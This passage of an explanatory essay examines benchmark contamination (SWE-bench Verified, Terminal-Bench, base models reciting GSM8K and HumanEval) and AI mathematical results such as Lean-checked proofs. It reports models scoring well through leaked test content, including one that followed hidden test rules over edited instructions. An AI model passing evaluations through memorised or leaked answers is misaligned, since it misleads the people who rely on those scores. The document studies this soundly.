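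The researchers matched the two sets on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems. They also asked people to pick out one new problem shown with four from GSM8K. People succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

Some models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 points (13 in another version of the abstract). In several families, including Phi and Mistral, scores fell at almost every model size, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Scores for many of the strongest models barely fell, and Zhang and colleagues report that every model could solve new problems to a considerable degree.

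Zhang and colleagues also found that models which assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, so the relationship is real but leaves most of the variation unexplained. They suggest that some models had partly memorized the benchmark. Benchmark-targeted training could produce the same pattern, because a model trained on thousands of imitations of GSM8K will also assign a higher probability to GSM8K's wording. The new problems may also have been slightly harder, though that doesn't easily explain why the drops were concentrated in particular model families.

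For the strongest models, a small fall in score on new problems is weak evidence that the data were clean. By the formula in the previous section, a model that solves 60% of new problems falls by 8 points if it has memorized a fifth of the test, while one that solves 95% would fall by only 5 points even if it had memorized every item. But a small fall is strong evidence that the model could have earned nearly the same score without a leak, which matters more when judging its ability.

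### SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well AI could program. Each of its 500 problems is a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems that distort the score in opposite directions.

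The first was contamination, which was possible because anyone can read the original fixes online. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each problem, trying different prompts to draw out what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash, given a problem's ID, reproduced details of the bug report and the exact fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 wrote out a fix from a fragment of the description. GPT-5 had seen the answers and might have given them away, so a second model checked the strongest cases to see whether it had. The audit shows that all three models had already seen some of the problems. OpenAI did not publish the share of problems affected, so nobody can work out from the audit how much this raised the models' scores.

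The second was that the tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details missing from the description, such as a function named `get_annotation`, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

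That percentage applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score roughly 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Some of the failures that seemed to show the models' limits were therefore probably due to flaws in the test.

The two faults also interact. One problem's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, so a good programmer who had never seen the project's later versions would fail. GPT-5.2 passed, and it mentioned in its written reasoning that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Passing such problems is better evidence of memory than of skill, and failing them is hardly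 evidence of anything.

OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming. That is reasonable for the last gain, from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, but the audit gives much less reason to dismiss the larger, earlier gains. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When it questioned models about that benchmark in the same way, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

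### Hidden rules and altered coding tasks

In autumn 2026, researchers found signs that a model had information about the contents of hidden tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives coding agents realistic computer tasks and checks the results with tests the agents can't see. The Chinese company Moonshot reported that its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7% (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation of K3.1 Pro by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, which the previous model, Kimi K3, never did. When the investigators edited a task so that it contradicted such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

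Qin and colleagues repeated the test with one attempt per task. An automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. When they asked the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't mention vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

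A model could guess some of these rules, since choirs have conventional ranges. K3's results give a rough idea of how often guesses or the judge's mistakes produce a match, and K3.1 Pro's rate was more than five times as high. The edited tasks are even stronger evidence of contamination, because a model making sensible guesses would have followed the new instructions. Information about these tests very probably reached the model during training, but we can't tell from this how much of the 65.7% depended on it.

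The evidence from altered coding tasks is weaker. The creators of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, wrote its tasks from scratch so that no model would have seen the solutions in pretraining. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo then changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match. They called the result MaxxBench. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions:

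| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

Qin and colleagues suggest that the models had adapted too closely to the original tasks. That may be right, but an extra requirement can also make a task harder, and the comparison includes no people and no model known to be uncontaminated. The two models' scores fell by such similar amounts that chance could easily explain the difference. The results would look much the same if both models had lost about 14 points because the tasks were harder. Correcting for difficulty, as Dekoninck and colleagues do, would help separate the two explanations.

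### Base models that recite the test

The main experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tests base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that makes a chatbot. "Benchleaking" in the title means contamination. Testers usually give a base model a few solved examples and one new question, then cut off its output after the answer, but Qin and colleagues let the models keep writing.

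A base model that has just answered a quiz question will naturally go on to invent another. But some models wrote out real questions from the rest of the test, with the correct answers, although the prompt contained none of them. After one question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued through the test in its published order, and 14 of its next 15 questions matched the real ones completely. In a HumanEval problem, it also reproduced the original author's misspelling "examble".

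The researchers counted an item only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer choices and the reference answer, ignoring capitalization and spacing. They tested four models on 20 benchmarks, including GPQA-Main, which has graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500, which has competition math problems.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
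| HumanEval items recited | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with recited items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE reproduced hundreds of questions exactly, which can't be a coincidence. Matches are weak evidence of contamination only on WinoGrande, where sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, so a model that sees one can work out the other. All four models matched 12% to 15% of WinoGrande, including the two that recited very little of the other benchmarks.

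The last row of the table shows what Qin and colleagues call the Anti-Hack score, which gives recited items zero credit but still counts them in the total. Under this scoring, ERNIE fell from first place to last.

### Why zero credit is not an estimate of ability

Marking a recited item wrong assumes that the model could not have solved it without the leak, which is false for many items. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7% because 158 of its 164 correct answers were marked wrong. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions, with more thorough tests and some different reference solutions. ERNIE recited nearly all of those questions too, but seldom with the HumanEval+ reference solutions, so few counted as leaked and its score was 78.7%. Because the questions are the same, a gap this large can't reflect a difference in the model's ability.

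Giving the recited items zero credit produces a lower bound. If the probe found every leak, ERNIE's average without leaks would be between 68.6 and 85.2. It would be 68.6 if ERNIE could solve none of the recited items on its own, and 85.2 if it could solve all those it got right.

The published figures allow a further check. Subtracting the recited items shows how ERNIE did on the others:

| Benchmark | Right, recited items | Right, other items |
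|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Main | 76% | 50% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% |

The leak seems to have helped ERNIE a great deal on GPQA-Main. On the two easier benchmarks, it did nearly as well on items it didn't recite as on those it did. If all 20 benchmarks were scored using only the items it didn't recite, its average would fall by only about one point, to 84.2, and it would still rank first.

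That figure is probably too generous. A model that recites 80% of a test has very likely trained on the other 20% too, and may have memorized those answers even if it doesn't write them out unprompted. In that case even the lower bound could be too high. The recited questions may also have been easier to begin with, which researchers could check by comparing a cleaner model's scores on the same two groups. Testing ERNIE on new questions, such as the unpublished part of GSM1k, would be better than either calculation.

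Other researchers try to recover a contaminated model's real ability by suppressing its memorized answers. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, tested such methods on models for which they also had a clean version. They warn that a method can reproduce the clean model's average score without matching its chance of success on any single question, for example by making half the questions too hard and leaving the other half equally too easy. They therefore compare the two models' chances of success question by question. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model because they have no clean version of it.

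### One model and one test

Contamination varied widely even within this one study, from 7% of HumanEval items for Hy3-preview to 96% for ERNIE. Yet ERNIE reproduced no complete item from MATH-500, where it scored 74.6%, the highest of the four models. The claim that "the benchmarks have leaked" is therefore too general to explain any particular score.

Contamination is a hypothesis about a particular model and a particular test, and the same method can produce evidence for it in one case and against it in another. A model that can't recite a test may still have seen it, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, but a large leak is less likely. Strong evidence supports discounting ERNIE's perfect score on HumanEval, but this probe didn't find the evidence needed to discount DeepSeek's average of 78.0 to the same degree.

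## Successes that contamination did not explain

If a model's high scores come from leaked test items, its scores should fall on fresh items, and it should not solve any problem whose answer nobody knows. On fresh grade-school math problems, scores fell in some model families but hardly at all among the strongest models. Harder mathematics allows a stricter test.

### Reworded competition problems

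For *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) read about 3,500 competition problems and kept 121 that ask the solver to build something. One asks for a 10-by-10 grid of numbers with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and rank at most 3, meaning that at most three rows determine the rest. Putting (i − j)² in row i and column j works for a grid of any size. A short program checks each submitted answer, so lucky guesses rarely pass.

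To look for contamination, the researchers had GPT-4o reword the problems and gave both versions to 12 of their 14 models. Scores on the two versions were nearly the same. The largest difference was 4.0 points, for OpenAI's o1-mini, with a margin of error of 3.6. That difference is no longer significant after correcting for testing 12 models. The researchers did not run this test on o1 and o3-mini, the two models with the highest scores.

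This is fairly weak evidence against contamination. It shows that the models did not depend on the exact wording, but a model that had memorized a solution could still recognize the problem when it was reworded. The Llama models described earlier gained a great deal from training on rewordings, so memorized answers can evidently help even when the wording differs.

Changing the numbers in the problems is a better test. Across 455 versions of the problems, o3-mini got 60.5% right, and it solved every version of 41.3% of the problems. By contrast, Balunović and colleagues say that people who solve one version can often solve them all, though the study didn't test any people. If o3-mini had been equally likely to get each version right, independently of the others, it would have solved every version of only about 15% of the problems, so its successes were concentrated in problems it could mostly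 do. Some of the remaining inconsistency may be due to slips, because a Google model tested on more extreme versions did worse as the answers grew longer.

None of this rules out a memorized method. Competition solutions are easy to find online, and a model trained on text about (i − j)² would pass at every size.

### Two olympiads in 2025

The USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2025 had six new problems that required full proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues collected models' answers within hours of the problems' release and had human experts grade them. Every model in the first version of the study averaged under 5%.

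The low olympiad scores were weak evidence that these models had memorized answers to other tests, although many readers took them as confirmation that earlier scores had come from leaks. The same kinds of model had done very well on that year's AIME, whose problems were only weeks old. AIME answers are whole numbers, while the olympiad requires proofs. Training had rewarded right final answers, which a model can often reach through an argument with gaps. The low scores were good evidence that these models could not write rigorous proofs.

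In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), on six problems that were just as new.

| Exam | Model | Graders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US olympiad, March | Models in the first version of the study | Experts working with the researchers | Under 5% |
| US olympiad, March | Gemini 2.5 Pro, released days after the exam | The same | About 25% |
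| IMO, July | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same research group | 31% |
| IMO, July | Unreleased OpenAI model | Three former IMO medallists | 83% |
| IMO, July | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | The IMO's own coordinators | 83% |

OpenAI's and Google's models both solved five problems completely and failed the sixth. They wrote ordinary prose within the contestants' time limits.

The improvement cannot have come from leaked items, since both exams were fresh. The July models were newer and used far more computing time. Google's model considered several approaches in parallel, and Google had given it good solutions to other problems and general advice about olympiads. Elicitation also mattered. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported that the public model also solved five of the six problems when they had it repeatedly check and revise its own proofs,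 so the 31% understated what that model could do.

Companies choose which results to announce, but they could not choose these problems, and the IMO's coordinators graded Google's answers. A sceptic can still point out that olympiad problems can often be solved with standard techniques that appear in thousands of older solutions.

### FrontierMath and the held-back problems

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, many of them at research level. The best models solved under 2%. A month later OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. In January 2025 it became public that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Some of the contributing mathematicians had not known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

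The suspicion was reasonable, because keeping a test unpublished prevents contamination only if the developer has not seen it. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April. The drop is not clear evidence of a leak, because the released model was a different version, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing time in its own test, and the set of problems had changed.

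Of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, OpenAI had access to 28 and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If a leak had raised its score, it should have done better on the 28. The 20 may have been easier, so the comparison can't rule out a small benefit from access, but access doesn't account for the score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 19% of the tier without such access, and later models have scored far higher than both.

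### Erdős problems, found and then solved

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, and Weil deleted the post.

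The critics were right to discount this success, and they did it properly. They identified the papers that contained the answers, so anyone could check. The episode was also a good reason to search the literature after every later announcement, since hundreds of Erdős problems have had little attention and some may have forgotten solutions.

Later proofs held up better under that search. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 281 early in 2026, a reader noticed that the result also follows from combining two much older theorems. The problem was therefore easier than its open status suggested, but the model had used a different proof. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in May 2026.

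The more specialists work on a problem, the less likely it is that a solution already exists and has been forgotten. Bloom could easily have missed a paper about one of several hundred questions, but a whole field is unlikely to have overlooked a proof of its central conjecture.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture in 2009 about answering yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits. It concerns how many fewer times a quantum computer has to look at the string than a classical computer does.

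After T looks, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T, and its value always lies between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. A small example is

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02, and the same holds for x₂.

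The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of 1/degree, however many bits there are. If this is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, substituting its value, and repeating until the polynomial is almost constant. The number of bits it reads would grow only as a power of T. Quantum computers therefore could not get by with exponentially fewer looks on most random strings, although they still can on strings with special structure, as in the quantum method for factoring numbers.

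The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language, accepted it.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons to believe the result: it has a Lean certificate, and human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. Four of those experts, Blanc, Docter and colleagues, explain the proof in four main steps in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026). They had settled a special case only three months earlier. Other specialists had built research programmes around the conjecture, so it is very unlikely that they would all have missed an earlier published proof.

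### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and others slowly lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, but many researchers expected that better methods could bring it down to 2.

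OpenAI's models proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes a trillion steps with the standard n³ method and a billion with an n^2.25 method. OpenAI released a method that achieves 9/4 in October 2026, and within three weeks *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had explained it and given an explicit version. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page paper with a partial machine-checked proof, which covers the exponent itself.

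The second half is particularly hard to attribute to anything the model had read, because a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove that the exponent was 2, which is false. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident in that value, and says he had expected a proof of any higher value to be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

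### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, says that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of the number expected if each whole number x were prime at random with probability 1/ln(x). Such a random process would have about the same error. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof made with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

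No person could read a proof of that length in a day, but people could check it in other ways. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

- The formal statement matches the hypothesis that mathematicians mean. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
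- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end is that same statement.
- Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result.

Each check rules out one way the pass could have been a marking error. On the day of the release, Aaronson (2026) also noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had.

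Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which became public on the same day as Alpöge's, could not have supplied a finished proof to copy. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours.

A larger qualification is Alpöge's own contribution. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) relays Alpöge's account that he steered the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what Claude could do with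 an expert, but weaker evidence of what it could do unaided. This objection has little force against OpenAI's October results, because most of them came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report relayed by Torres.

Success on famous problems could also reflect selection, if AI happened to solve the ones that suited it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks this was a fair question about earlier results but not about this proof, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a milestone decades in advance. That is a good reply to the worry about selection after the fact, but an incomplete one, since a proof of any of several other celebrated conjectures would have made as much news.

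### Approximate retrieval

Even when no one can find a stored answer, sceptics can say that the model retrieved something close to one. Kambhampati uses the phrase "universal approximate retrieval" to mean that a model reconstructs plausible text from everything it was trained on, so its output can be new without any reasoning behind it. He recommends using models to suggest ideas and a separate, dependable program to check them.

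The Lean-checked proofs fit this recommendation rather well. A model can propose a step and, if Lean rejects it, try again until something passes. A model with Lean is indeed a different system from a model without it, and on this reading much of the success is due to the checker.

A proof checker can only verify proofs that something else has found. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and each step could use any of 100 known facts. That gives 100^50, or 10^100, possible sequences, far too many to try at random even if a great many of them were valid proofs. The model must have been very good at choosing promising steps, which is most of what people mean by finding a proof.

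The phrase explains something only if it rules something out. If it means that models can only produce answers close to published ones, it predicted failure on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and the matrix exponent, and those proofs refute it. If it covers any new argument that a model assembles from what it has learned, no proof could count against it, but it then fits success and failure equally well and gives no reason to discount either.

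### Recombining known methods

There is much better direct evidence for recombination. PSI names earlier work by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang and by David Reimer as sources of ideas for its proof, and Blanc and colleagues relate each of the four steps to existing literature. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Anthropic said that an August 2026 result on the same subject was a way of extending mathematicians' ideas.

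Recombination is a largely accurate description of what the models do, but if it were a reason to deny that they can do mathematics, it would also disqualify most mathematicians. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s using techniques from many other people and a link that Ken Ribet had established between the theorem and a conjecture about elliptic curves. Nobody concludes that Wiles was merely recombining. The experts who studied the PSI proof wrote that it "draws on and extends" several lines of work, and mathematicians praise each other's work in the same terms.

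A narrower claim is that models can combine known tools but cannot invent new ones. An expert could refute this by finding a construction in an AI proof that has no precedent, and there is already a candidate. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages in which Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the codes that researchers normally use. This was a first impression on the night of the release, and a closer reading might still find a precedent.

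Marcus doubts that the Riemann proof is technically innovative. The proof was released as 17 million lines with no paper to explain them. Two days later, almost nobody had had time to look for a new technique, so the lack of a known one was weak evidence against innovation.

In September 2026, Aaronson complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* of a "neverending shell game" in which people accept each new achievement as obvious and demand the next one. Asking for an invented tool avoids this problem if the person says beforehand what would count as one and applies the same test to human proofs.

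### Success rates and unchecked work

On open problems, one success can outweigh a hundred failures as evidence of ability, but it is weak evidence of reliability. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but found a new related result while trying.

Wrong proofs that no program had checked were published and later retracted, so the certified results are reliable partly because Lean checked them. A user who asks a similar model for a long argument in prose doesn't get that check.

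Many tasks have no such checker. Even Yudkowsky, who regards the Riemann proof as an alarming sign, expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". There is no such test for whether a business plan is wise or a line of research is worth pursuing, so these proofs are only indirect evidence about a model's judgement on such questions.

Explaining a proof is one of the tasks that Lean doesn't grade, and early reports suggest that AI does it poorly. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper too badly written to read without AI help, and its citations often irrelevant. De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to give people understanding, so an argument nobody can follow is not a proof. Their view would change the meaning of "proof" but not whether the hypothesis is true. Their objection also doesn't apply to every AI result, because Blanc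 and colleagues understood PSI's proof well enough to explain it to others, with some help from Anthropic's public models.

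## How well past failures and past successes predicted later systems

A test result that is accurate for one model can be wrong for the next. People deciding what to study, build or regulate mostly want to know what AI will do in a few years, so many disputes about what a failure means are disputes about what later systems will be able to do.

### From one model to its successors

Enough failures under good conditions can make it very probable that a particular model cannot do a task. They support the broader claim that models of that kind cannot do it, including models that don't exist yet, only if we can identify the cause of the failures and give a reason to expect the same cause in later models. Work on the reversal curse, for example, traced that failure to the way the models were trained.

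Suppose a later model is certain to fail if it still has the cause of an older model's failure, and has a 20% chance of failing for some other reason if it doesn't. Someone who is 90% sure that the cause will remain should put the chance of failure at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 92%. Someone who is 20% sure should put it at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. Both have seen the same failure, and watching the older model fail another thousand times would do little to settle their disagreement.

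Later models usually pass the tests that earlier ones passed, but using a past success to forecast performance on a different task assumes that both tasks draw on the same ability.

### Sawing the door in half

In a critique of the language model GPT-2, Marcus listed examples in which it lost track of simple events. GPT-3, released in 2020, handled the same examples well. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, then wrote harder ones. Their article in *MIT Technology Review* that August, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, concluded that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about." In one test, someone wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw.

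Marcus and Davis published the results of all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague ran the tests, most of them at two settings. They were fairly careful, and their verdict on GPT-3 was defensible. But they also claimed that such a system learns how people use words and does not learn about the world. If correct, that claim should have been just as true of GPT-3's successors.

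Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the prediction explicit in January 2022. He said that even a distant successor of GPT-3 would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because he believed no text explains this. He gave a fuller argument in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. By his estimate, the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes. A language model's training text comes to about 2 × 10^13 bytes, 50 times less, although a person would need 170,000 years to read it.

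By then GPT-4 had already done well on everyday physics. In their 2023 study, Bubeck and colleagues asked a text-only version how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book, to spread the weight of the laptop. This is one example chosen by the researchers, but they had made up the puzzle themselves, and LeCun's argument implied that any such success was unlikely. The byte count was a poor guide because much of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment before, while people write down what they have noticed.

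LeCun's wider claim is still open. *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the blog Language Log, quotes him as saying that reaching human-level AI by "just scaling up LLMs" is "just not going to happen." Today's leading models also learn by reinforcement and use tools, so their successes don't directly test a claim about scaling alone. The claim would be easier to test if LeCun specified which additions make a system more than a scaled-up language model.

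Famous failures can also become poor tests, as the Tom Cruise question did. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 an old nonsense question again. GPT-3 had earlier invented links between Donald Trump's tweets and the price of krill, but now it gave the same sensible answer every time. The title suggests that OpenAI may have fixed particular answers, and only new questions could show whether it had.

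### From 3% to 96% in eighteen months

The ARC tests are a better record of failures that did not last, because outsiders scored each generation of models on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 uses grid puzzles like those described earlier, but harder. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player must work out by playing.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
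| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | No result | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The early figures come from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which also reports that people could solve every game. The later figures are from ARC Prize, as quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

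Leading models could not play these games in March 2026, but anyone who expected that to last was proved wrong within eight months. The low scores showed how far the models were from passing but not how fast they were improving, and nobody had established that the cause of the failures would persist.

The 30-point gap between the two setups means that the test conditions caused some of the remaining failures. A tester could check whether the adapted setup supplies part of the answer by also trying it with a weaker model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), adds that Astra needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games. This is weaker evidence than the verified score because any developer can practise on public games.

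### Failures that have lasted so far

Models have made much less progress at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had strong preferences. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

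With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5 points. Fable 5's 60% is therefore only about two standard errors above guessing, so the rerun is weak evidence that newer models are worse, but good evidence that they had not caught up with people. A commenter on *TASTE* at the web forum LessWrong doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That may be right, but it would explain the models' low scores only if they improve with more time and a search tool.

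Because the benchmark counts agreement with people as success, it could also mark models wrong when they are right and the researchers are wrong. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence against this explanation. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers people published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. The proposals unlike any human paper did worst in blind expert review, which suggests that the models were not finding good ideas that people had overlooked.

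This failure covers only part of research judgement, though. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also cite analyses in which AI's skill at directing experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

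Chatbots also still get simple facts wrong. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the ordinary website, which greatly weakens Anthropic's explanation.

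These failures probably have different causes. Developers have no automatic checker for research proposals to train a model against, which is a reason to expect slower progress on research judgement until someone finds a good training signal. The lack of a checker doesn't explain the voting errors, since developers can check poll closing times on an official website. The TASTE results also span only three months, less time than the models' failure on ARC-AGI-3 lasted.

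### Passing the exam and doing the job

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which Americans must pass to practise law. Many readers took this as a sign that the model could soon do a lawyer's work.

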